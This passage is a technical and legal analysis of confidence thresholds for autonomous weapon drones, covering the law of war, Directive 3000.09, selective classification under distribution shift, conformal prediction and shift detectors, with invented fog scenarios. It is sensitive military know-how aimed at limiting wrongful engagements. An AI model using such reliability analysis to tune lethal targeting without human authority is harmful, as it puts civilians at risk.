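The practical difference is largest for very valuable targets. If the military gain weighs four times as much as the possible harm, the formula permits an attack whenever $p$ exceeds 0.2, even if the object is three times as likely to be civilian as military. Schmitt and Schauss accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack, but the formula contains no minimum, and Haque's standard would prohibit this attack. A fixed minimum also protects against inflated estimates of a target's value when a weapon decides alone. If commanders can raise the threshold but not lower it below that minimum, such an estimate cannot make the drone fire on weak evidence.

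In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the International Committee of the Red Cross also says that the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. It has proposed legal limits on the duration, area and scale of armies' use of autonomous weapons.

The duty to verify affects the threshold too. If the drone can fly closer or send the picture to an operator, abstaining causes only a short delay. If the loss is 0.1 for the delay and 100 for a wrong engagement, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.999. A drone with a working radio link should therefore have a higher threshold than one whose link the enemy has jammed, even though no operator can stop the jammed drone's mistakes.

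### One school bus in ten

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull describes a hypothetical drone much like the one in this example. It circles over a set area and dives into any armoured vehicle it detects. In tests, it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

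These error rates do not settle whether using the drone is lawful. The law requires attackers to make reasonable, good-faith decisions based on what they know or should know. It does not require certainty or make them strictly liable for every civilian death. Risking a bus full of children for the sake of hitting one armoured vehicle seems unacceptable to Trumbull, but the risk depends on how many buses the drone meets and who is in them, so the second error rate does no harm over open desert with no buses.

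Trumbull therefore has the commander limit when and where the drone operates. At night, a bus is unlikely to have children on board. The commander can also locate the schools, where buses usually park, and keep the drone at least 500 feet away from them. In a city, a smaller warhead reduces the harm to people near a correctly identified target. With these limits, the operator still does not know when or where the drone will strike, but can be confident that it will not hit civilian objects or do excessive harm.

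The argument works only if the error rates stay the same under the new limits. If the testers measured them by day, flying at night changes the light and perhaps the sensor, and the drone could misidentify many more than one bus in ten. It could also start to misidentify other vehicles, such as delivery lorries that work at night. A commander who restricts the drone to night flights therefore needs error rates measured at night. Trumbull acknowledges that a system trained on synthetic data may perform "slightly differently" in new surroundings. Flynn and colleagues' radar networks, which were trained on synthetic data, had poor accuracy on measured images, which suggests that the difference can be much larger.

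The example also leaves out the confidence score, although both error rates depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce both the share of buses hit and the share of armoured vehicles recognised, so the designers would have to choose which pair of rates to accept. They cannot settle the other legal questions by choosing a threshold. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a bridge or a covered pickup is one only if its location, purpose or use makes it so at the time. Even a classification score of 0.99 does not indicate how a pickup is being used or who is standing next to a tank.

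### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that such a weapon will complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

A drone that holds fire when its confidence score is below 0.95 partly meets this requirement. But the directive does not mention confidence scores, and an overconfident network's score may stay above 0.95 when the network is wrong, in which case the drone would not hold fire.

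The directive is more specific about changes in conditions. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the input data and the weapon's use, and to identify when a change in design or environment calls for more testing. If the algorithms, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, the weapon needs new senior reviews before development and before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

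Later changes to a weapon must be suitably tested to ensure they have not weakened its safety features. A classifier that adapts its own weights on patrol fits poorly with that rule because each update takes effect before anyone can test it.

The directive does not give a minimum score or a maximum error rate. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and rejects cutting the risk as far as possible by never engaging. In the terms of Chow's rule, the Pentagon treats abstaining as a loss but does not quantify that loss in the directive.

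The 2023 text remained in force through 2025. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

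### Letting confidence decide when a human checks

A system can also use the score to decide how closely humans check a target. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff proposed such a design at the US Army War College in the early 2020s, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expected a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for analysts to check each detection. They found a single fixed threshold inadequate because setting it too high would leave analysts with more detections than they could check, while setting it too low would let more errors pass unchecked.

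Their controller takes two inputs from 0 to 100: the network's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, set with a dial. Each input can belong partly to two of the categories "low", "moderate" and "high". In their example, a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.25. If two rules give moderate human involvement (0.5), one gives the minimum (0) and one gives the maximum (1), the average is 0.5 and the controller selects moderate involvement.

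A human always makes the final decision to fire, but human involvement in the earlier steps varies. With maximum involvement, a person verifies the result of every step. With moderate involvement, a person intervenes only if the network's confidence falls below a strict limit or the estimated risk to bystanders and friendly troops exceeds one. With minimum involvement, software handles every step before the decision to fire.

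The design adjusts to the situation much as Schmitt and Schauss think the law does. A commander can choose a low tolerance in a crowded city and a high one when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. But a setting of 33 has no stated cost ratio behind it, so two commanders could choose the same number and mean different things by it. If the dial were marked with cost ratios and the software used Chow's rule to compute the threshold from them, the judgement would be explicit and others could review it.

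A more serious weakness is that the controller sends confident errors to the people least likely to catch them. If a civilian lorry in snow scores 0.97 for "military truck", it may get the minimum checking, while a real military truck that scores 0.40 gets much more. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that a classifier trained on summer images is likely to make mistakes in winter, and they recommend retraining it as new images arrive. Until it is retrained, the officer who authorises the strike is the only check left. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the controller when they described it, so its effect on errors is unknown.

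That officer may have very little time. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that people who supervise fast systems end up approving whatever the machine recommends. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to notice a school bus in a clear picture, but probably not to identify a lorry in snow.

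### What is not public

The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear early that year whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review. A spokesperson had said in 2019 that none had needed to.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the directive or these statements whether a given American weapon uses a confidence threshold. If one does, they do not know the threshold's value, the cost ratio behind it, or who chose it. They also do not know the weather and sensor settings under which engineers calibrated the scores, or whether a commander can change the threshold in the field.

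## How error and abstention rates drift at a fixed threshold

Whoever sets the drone's threshold at 0.95 also fixes how often it holds fire and how often it is wrong when it acts, but only for the conditions in which engineers measured those rates. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, therefore define coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$ over the conditions of use. For a score $S$, a threshold $\tau$ and conditions $D$,

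$$c(\tau,D)=\mathbb{P}_D(S\ge\tau), \qquad r(\tau,D)=\mathbb{P}_D(\hat Y\neq Y \mid S\ge\tau).$$

The drone keeps $\tau$ at 0.95 in all weather, but its error and abstention rates both depend on $D$. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 detections in each of three conditions, for a better network than the one in the earlier abstention example. The last column treats every action as an engagement, with a penalty of 20 for each wrong engagement and 1 for each time the drone holds fire.

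| Conditions | Scores of 0.95 or more | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 700 | 7 | 0.70 | 1% | 440 |
| Thick fog | 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 1% | 840 |
| Ground fog | 650 | 130 | 0.65 | 20% | 2,950 |

Thick fog blurs the whole image and lowers most scores, so the drone abstains more often and is much less useful, but it is still right 99 times in 100 when it acts. Ground fog hides only wheels and tracks, so the network mistakes many civilian lorries for armoured carriers and still gives them high scores. The drone then acts almost as often as in clear weather and makes nearly 19 times as many mistakes. If it never fired, the total penalty would be only 1,000.

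The drone can measure its coverage in flight by counting how many scores reach 0.95. In clear weather, about 70 of every 100 vehicles should pass, give or take 5. Thick fog lowers this to 20, which the software would detect quickly, but the 65 in ground fog looks like ordinary variation. A coverage alarm would therefore sound in thick fog, where the drone is still accurate, and probably not in ground fog, where it isn't. Over 1,000 vehicles, a drop to 65% would be statistically detectable, but a change in traffic could cause the same drop.

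Unlike coverage, selective risk can't be measured without knowing what the vehicles really were. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) likewise computes coverage from unlabelled inputs, but for risk it has to assume that the chance of error on a given input has not changed. Few labels would be needed to show that the ground fog had raised the risk. At a risk of 20%, the chance that 30 accepted answers are all correct is about one in 800. However, even 30 reliable labels are hard to get while the fog lasts.

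### When the evidence gets thinner

A video experiment shows milder versions of both patterns. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that takes images and text, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The questions were causal (why or how something happened), temporal (the order of events) or descriptive (who, what or where). The model usually received 15 to 18 frames of each video, but only six in a second run. It stated a confidence with each answer, and the software accepted answers whose confidence was above a threshold of 0.71.

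| Questions | Coverage, all frames | Coverage, six frames | Selective risk, all frames | Selective risk, six frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 53.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Causal | 57% | 40% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Temporal | 53% | 40% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Descriptive | 81% | 81% | 7.4% | 13.6% |

Ortiz considers this a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 when it lost two thirds of its frames. That seems too harsh for the questions as a whole. Without a threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames cannot have held two thirds of the useful information, and Ortiz concedes that videos can be repetitive. The threshold kept selective risk steady but reduced coverage somewhat, as it did in the thick fog.

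The results for descriptive questions were more like those for ground fog. Coverage did not change, but selective risk nearly doubled, from 6 errors among 81 accepted answers to 11. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Still, they show how overall risk can stay steady while risk rises in one group, and a drone sent to an area where that group is common would have the higher risk.

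Ortiz also computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters. With frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. Monitoring coverage would hardly have revealed the drop in accuracy. Ortiz recommends monitoring the input directly, for instance by counting frames. The experiment covers one model and one set of questions. Strong image compression barely affected the results, so the effect depends heavily on the kind of degradation.

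### The gap to a perfect ranking

Whether a higher threshold would lower the drone's risk in ground fog depends on the confidence scores of the 130 errors. If they all score between 0.95 and 0.97, a threshold of 0.97 removes them. If they are spread evenly among the right answers, every threshold above 0.95 leaves a risk of 20%.

Rabanser and Papernot measure this against the ideal model that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. If a network is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 as long as $c \le a$, and $a/c$ beyond that. The gap is

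$$\Delta(c) = \min\Bigl(1,\frac{a}{c}\Bigr) - \text{accuracy on the accepted answers}.$$

Suppose the network is right on 700 of the 1,000 vehicles in ground fog. An ideal ranking would let the drone act on 650 without error, so the gap is 0.20. In clear weather it is 0.01. Rabanser and Papernot prove that the sum of five terms limits the size of the gap:

| Source of the gap | Example for the drone | What reduces it |
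|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous inputs | A lorry and a carrier look identical in the image | A second sensor or a closer view |
| Limited network | The network cannot learn a difference that the image contains | A larger network |
| Ranking errors | A misclassified lorry scores higher than a correctly classified tank | Ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
| Small samples | Engineers measured the gap on only 50 images | More test images |
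| Imperfect training and dataset shift | The drone meets fog that was missing from its training | Training on foggy images, or adaptation |

The five terms set an upper limit on the gap rather than dividing it into exact shares. They also overlap, since a larger network often ranks its answers better too. Engineers need the shift term when they estimate the other terms in clear weather. With labelled foggy images, they could measure the effect of fog directly as more ambiguity, a less suitable network and a poorer ranking. Without such images, the theory gives little protection, because its limit on the shift term grows with the difference between training and test images.

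In experiments, the gap grew as conditions got worse. Rabanser and Papernot pooled results from 15 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images and found that accuracy on the accepted answers fell further below the ideal as severity increased. The gap also grew when a cancer-detection network received tissue slides from a new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot plot these results but don't tabulate them. Lehmann and colleagues' cloud tests suggest how large the gap could get, as the average gap there was about five times as large at grade 3 as on clear images.

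### Why rescaling does not improve the ranking

Order-preserving recalibration cannot close a gap caused by poor ranking, because for any such recalibration $\phi$,

$$S \ge \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \phi(S) \ge \phi(\tau),$$

so at a given coverage the drone accepts the same vehicles as before. Recalibrating and keeping the threshold at 0.95 has the same effect as keeping the old scores and moving the threshold.

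Suppose engineers could obtain labels in the ground fog and recalibrate perfectly. If the errors were concentrated just above 0.95, those scores would drop and the drone would keep engaging vehicles with higher scores. If the errors were spread evenly, every score above 0.95 would become 0.80 and the drone would never fire. This would prevent mistaken strikes but make the drone useless, even though the network still classifies four in five of these vehicles correctly.

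Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, so raw scores of 0.999 and 0.96 become identical if they fall in the same interval. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classification.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It can change the order of two images' scores. The score at temperature $T$ is

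$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}}-z_j)/T}}.$$

With two classes the sum has one term, so the image with the larger margin always scores higher. With more classes, the weaker alternatives also count, and they count for more as $T$ rises. Suppose one image has a logit of 4.2 for "tank" and 0 for the other three classes, and another has 3 for "tank", 0 for "armoured carrier" and −5 for the rest. At $T=1$ the first image scores higher (0.957 against 0.952), but at $T=1.5$ the second does (0.873 against 0.846).

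Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare. Changing the ranking itself reduced the gap in their CIFAR-100 tests. Ensembles of five models helped most, and self-adaptive training, which corrects doubtful labels as the model trains, helped slightly.

They also suggest checking whether the ranking can still improve by training a small second network to predict, from the main network's internal features, whether its answer is wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the ranking can improve. On photographs of 196 car models, the closest of their datasets to the drone's task, every method except the ensemble had room for improvement. These photographs were not degraded, however.

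### Scores that use the margin

Liang and colleagues propose ranking answers by the margin between the two largest logits. Dividing all logits by a temperature scales every margin by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. They prove that the softmax ranking approaches the margin ranking as the temperature approaches zero, because the second-largest logit then outweighs all the smaller ones.

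The tests used EVA, a large model that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives the average selective risk over all coverages up to 10%, so it covers only the model's most confident answers. Each shifted test also included the original images.

| Test images | Softmax score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 3.20% | 0.16% |
| With artificially damaged copies | 4.52% | 0.24% |
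| With objects from unknown classes | 13.1% | 1.04% |
| With both | 5.21% | 0.34% |

When unknown objects were included, risk under the softmax score rose steeply as coverage approached zero, so raising the threshold at low coverage would have made the accepted answers worse.

These differences are hard to reconcile with the view that temperature barely affects the ranking, because a low enough temperature would turn the softmax ranking into the margin ranking, which was far better here. The number of classes probably explains much of the disagreement. With 1,000 classes, a softmax score of 0.95 can correspond to any margin from 2.9 to 9.9, depending on how many other classes share the remaining probability. With the drone's four classes the range is only 2.9 to 4.0, and with two classes the two rankings are identical. The benefit of ranking by margin should therefore be much smaller for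 the drone than for EVA.

The margin's advantage over softmax also disappeared under some natural shifts. On wildlife camera images, including some from new locations, the average risk among the most confident tenth was 1.84% with the margin and 1.38% with softmax. The two were practically equal over all coverages, both on these images and on product reviews by new customers.

In a simulated example with two-dimensional data, Liang and colleagues found that margins lost their advantage at high coverage once strong noise had thoroughly mixed the classes. They consider this less worrying because nobody would deploy such a poor classifier. But flight conditions can make a drone's classifier this poor even if it was good when approved.

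### Scores that use likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the network classifies correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the rule that accepts the fewest wrong ones puts a threshold on $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. If $\pi$ is the network's overall accuracy and $q(x)$ its chance of being right about input $x$, Bayes' rule gives

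$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A softmax score equal to $q(x)$ for every image would therefore already rank images well. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this because it concerns only averages.

To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. A new image scores higher the closer its internal features are to the first group and the further they are from the second. They measure distance either to class averages or to the nearest stored images. They also add this score to the margin.

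The next table compares these scores using a measure that is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one. The distances are to class averages. "Damaged" means the highest severity grade, and the shifted tests again include the original data.

| Network and test data | Softmax | Margin | Distances | Margin and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, original photographs | 0.256 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.155 |
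| EVA, damaged | 0.215 | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.143 |
| EVA, sketches | 0.319 | 0.197 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| EVA, unknown objects | 0.260 | 0.189 | 0.137 | 0.176 |
| ResNet50, original photographs | 0.248 | 0.201 | 0.392 | 0.189 |
| ResNet50, damaged | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.180 |
| ResNet50, sketches | 0.196 | 0.225 | 0.390 | 0.215 |
| Text classifier, reviews by new customers | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.422 | 0.401 |

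Combining margin and distances was the safest choice for damaged photographs. Distances alone worked best for unknown objects, but the evidence for this comes only from EVA. On ResNet50, a smaller and older network, distances alone did much worse than the ordinary softmax score, and softmax beat everything else on sketches. The ResNet50 results, which show only a modest gain, are probably the better guide for a small network on board a drone.

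The error rate can rise even when the uncertainty score ranks predictions as well as before. Adding damaged images to the test set improved the ranking measure for ResNet50 with softmax from 0.248 to 0.203, but the average selective risk rose from 9.7% to 22.6% because the network made more mistakes. The better ranking may come partly from mixing clear and damaged images, because a score can do well by placing the clear ones first. A drone that spends its whole patrol in fog would not get this benefit, since it has no clear images.

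The likelihood-ratio method is also vulnerable to shift, because it is optimal only for the densities in the conditions of use, while its stored features come from training images. It also needs examples of the network's mistakes, and a network that classifies nearly all its training images correctly provides few. Engineers could use held-out images instead. With one version of the method, about one labelled photograph per class was enough to match the performance of the margin alone on the original photographs, and more data improved the result.

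### A better ranking still needs a threshold

The measures in these comparisons average over all thresholds, so they cannot show whether one fixed threshold keeps its error rate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, make this explicit. They prove that the average selective risk over all coverages equals

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln(1-G(x))\,\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],$$

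where $G(x)$ is the share of inputs that score no higher than $x$, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An error in the middle of the ranking gets a weight of 0.69, and one that outscores 99% of inputs gets 4.6. Only the rank of a score matters. If fog raised every score from 0.93 to 0.96 and kept the order, this average would stay the same, but the drone would start to fire.

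The error rate at a fixed margin threshold drifts in the same way, because answers with the same margin can be right much less often in fog, as in the earlier two-class example. Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to later work. Choosing it with more statistical care does not solve the problem, since *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) traces excess errors under shift to the changed data, not to the rules that set the threshold.

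Distances to stored images could be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. If fog moves an image's features far from both groups, the two distances become nearly equal and the logarithm of their ratio approaches zero. A threshold well above zero would then make the drone hold fire, even if the softmax score stayed high. Adding the margin could remove this protection, because the margin can keep growing. If the network produces nearly the same features for a lorry in fog as for an armoured carrier in clear air, both the distances and the score will be wrong.

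## Safeguards beyond the model's own confidence

Because the error rate at a fixed threshold varies with conditions, engineers can add safeguards that rely on labelled calibration images, signs that the input has changed, or instruments that measure the weather directly.

### Conformal prediction

In its standard form, conformal prediction builds its sets of possible classes in four steps:

1. Engineers collect $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
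2. For each image they compute $s_i = 1 - p(\text{true class})$, which is high when the network gave the true class little probability.
3. They choose a miss rate $\alpha$, sort the values, and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the cut-off $q$.
4. For a new image, the software reports every class whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 950th smallest value. If that value is 0.90, the drone reports every class with a probability of at least 0.10. For an image with probabilities of 0.85 for tank and 0.12 for armoured carrier, it reports the set {tank, armoured carrier}.

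The guarantee is that the set $C(X)$ contains the true class $Y$ at the chosen rate, on average:

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability is the inclusion rate. The proof assumes that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 0.95 probability of being among the 950 smallest. The proof holds however bad the network is, but a bad network produces large sets.

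A 95% inclusion rate does not guarantee an error rate of at most 5% among engaged targets. Suppose the drone acts only when the set contains a single class, and 800 of 1,000 vehicles get larger sets, so it holds fire on them. All 50 misses allowed at a 95% inclusion rate can fall among the other 200 vehicles, which would make one action in four wrong. In general, if a share $c$ of the sets contains one class, selective risk can reach $\alpha/c$.

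Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *SHIFT-JEV* on language models that choose among fixed options. With a target of 10%, the error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests on shifted data for a small model and in 9 of 27 for a larger one. They attribute this to the kind of guarantee the rule provides. However, a threshold on the same score, certified for selective risk on earlier data, also failed in 15 tests for the small model and 5 for the larger one, so the kind of guarantee can't be the whole explanation, and much of the failure is due to the shift.

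### Weighted and online versions

If the inputs have changed in a known way, engineers can give each calibration image its importance weight $w(x)$, as in the reweighted temperature fit. The cut-off for a new image $x$ is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose the calibration weights add up to 300 and a foggy image has a weight of 20. The foggy image then has 20/320, or 6.25%, of the total weight, which leaves the calibration images with 93.75%, less than the required 95%. The prediction set therefore contains every class, and the drone abstains. The guarantee requires the same assumptions as the reweighted temperature fit, including that the class probabilities for any given image do not change.

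A few heavily weighted calibration images can mostly determine the cut-off. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how evenly the weight is spread. If 4 of 100 calibration images have a weight of 20 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 5.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The models predicted numbers, such as the strength of concrete, with intervals meant to include the true value 95% of the time. The new data overlapped with the training data under mild shift, but under severe shift they lay outside the training range or came from a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from training.

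| Method | Known conditions | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Conformal, adaptive width | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Weighted conformal, where it answered | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Weighted conformal prediction maintained its coverage by abstaining on 85% of the severely shifted points, and its last figure covers only the four datasets where it made any predictions. The conformal Gaussian process reached 75% coverage with intervals that averaged two thirds of the whole range of values. Among the methods that never abstained, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and a statistical test showed that no method was consistently best.

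Abstention was usually the right response when new data lay outside the range of the calibration data, but the few answers given there could still be unreliable. For concrete older than any in the calibration data, the weighted method answered 3% of the time, and only 67% of those answers included the true value. Under mild shift, it abstained on 54% of points in a dataset with an effective sample size of 12, and on almost none where the effective sample size exceeded 120. On the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of points with them and 26% with estimated weights, so the abstentions were caused by a shortage of relevant data.

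The weighted method does not detect when inputs look the same but their meaning has changed. With the new engine fault, it gave an answer 63% of the time and its intervals included 97% of the true values, but that coverage was not guaranteed. The equivalent for the drone is the covered pickup that looks the same but has gone back to a farmer.

Exchangeability can also fail in clear weather. When Lawal and colleagues split measurements from the same engine between training and calibration, the inclusion rate on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points and the intervals became narrower. Splitting video frames of the same truck causes the same problem, so all frames of a vehicle belong in the same set.

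Online conformal methods correct the cut-off as labels arrive. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one in 2021 that updates the miss rate after each answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set left out the true class and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095 and makes the next sets larger, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance at one miss in twenty, so the long-run inclusion rate reaches the target under any shift. But as in the simulated-arena experiment, the method needs the true class after every answer, and it still controls inclusion, not wrong engagements.

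### Detectors for changed images

A shift detector ignores the answer and asks how unusual the image is. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's internal features $h(x)$ with the average features $\mu_k$ of each class:

$$d(x) = \min_k\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_k\bigr).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. If one feature normally has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 25, a change of 5 in the first adds 25 to the distance, and the same change in the second adds 1. The method assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a variant that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. Nearest-neighbour detectors do not assume a shape and measure the distance to the closest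 stored training images.

Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ensemble methods are all good at detecting images unlike the training data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports tests of CIFAR-10-trained networks on house numbers, unrelated objects and pure noise. A Mahalanobis method rated a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one 94.8% of the time, compared with 89.7% for nearest neighbours and 88.3% for an ensemble. The Mahalanobis figure is inflated because that method had trained on other house numbers.

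Bad imaging conditions are harder to detect. At the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, ran the same kind of comparison between clean photographs and artificially damaged ones. Guessing would give 50%:

| Detector | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an object detector | 53% | 62% | 78% |
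| Mahalanobis distance | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| Nearest neighbour | 66% | 72% | 79% |
| Activation histograms | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| Branch trained on image damage | 89% | 90% | 97% |

The last row shows the paper's own method. A small extra network learns to place images with the same damage close together, regardless of what they show, and the software measures each image's distance from the average clean image. In real snow, rain and fog, the method's rate ranged from 64% to 91%, or from 72% to 97% when the training included synthetic weather.

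Training a separate branch makes sense because an object detector learns to ignore blur and haze, so its features retain little trace of them. This is also a problem for Lehmann and colleagues' suggestion that abstention should rely on features instead of confidence. In their cloud tests, overconfidence tended to be worst where the features changed least, so a distance computed from those features would probably miss many of the cases that matter most. They did not test the suggestion.

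Activation-based detectors can also learn from unlabelled field images. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) describes TARDIS, which records a network's activations on known and new images, then groups images with similar activations. It labels new images "shifted" if their group contains few known images, and trains a simple classifier to recognise them. This method assumes that shifted images form their own groups.

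Even when true labels replaced these guesses, the results on satellite images varied greatly. The classifier separated floods in Nepal from floods in the American Midwest almost perfectly. When set to recognise 95% of one group, it misjudged 32% of the other in the comparison between western and eastern Europe, and 78% in the test on roads, a class left out of training.

Slight changes are hard to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) attributes poor detection of light fog to how little such images differ from the training data. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) reports that, in radar target recognition, alarm thresholds tuned on a few unknown targets become less accurate as new kinds appear. A model can also be right about an unusual image or wrong about a normal one, so Becker and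 colleagues present their distance measure as a warning about imaging conditions, not as an estimate of correctness.

### Tests on batches

A change too small to notice in one image may show up over many. Suppose the network normally labels 20% of vehicles as military, so that 50 vehicles should give about 10 military labels and 40 civilian ones. If it returns 25 of each, the chi-squared statistic is

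$$\frac{(25-10)^2}{10}+\frac{(25-40)^2}{40} = 28.1,$$

far above the usual limit of 3.84.

In tests by Saeed and colleagues, a check on predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in class proportions. Monitors of confidence and features detected at most 1%, as each input still looked normal. The label check needed about 36 items on average to detect a change, which would take nine hours on a patrol that meets four vehicles an hour. It also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

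After an alarm, the software switched to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, the share of streams with more than 10% errors fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. An alarm shows that conditions have changed, but not which threshold would be safe under the new conditions.

### Why unlabelled data cannot bound the error

Two districts could produce exactly the same pictures in ground fog, even though the vehicles scored above 0.95 for "armoured carrier" are carriers in one district and civilian lorries whose wheels the fog hides in the other. A procedure without labels from the district receives the same data in both, so it must give the same result. If it certifies an error rate of 1% in the first district, it also certifies 1% in the second, where nearly every engagement of these vehicles is wrong. More images or a better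 detector would not help, because the pictures from the two districts are identical.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that determining accuracy from unlabelled data is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Every method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it on familiar data equals the known accuracy. The share of answers above the same threshold on new data is then the estimated accuracy. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. In ground fog, where confidence scores stay high, the estimate would barely fall.

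*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise argues that, without an assumption about how labels depend on inputs, an error bound contains a term that unlabelled data cannot determine.

*Certify or Refuse* calculates how much unfamiliar input is too much when the familiar part still behaves as before. Suppose a share $u$ of vehicles appears in conditions without any labelled examples, and the drone must act on at least a share $\beta$ of all vehicles. At most $1-u$ of its actions can concern familiar conditions. If every other answer is wrong, selective risk is at least $1-(1-u)/\beta$. It can stay at or below $\alpha$ only if

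$$u \le 1-(1-\alpha)\beta.$$

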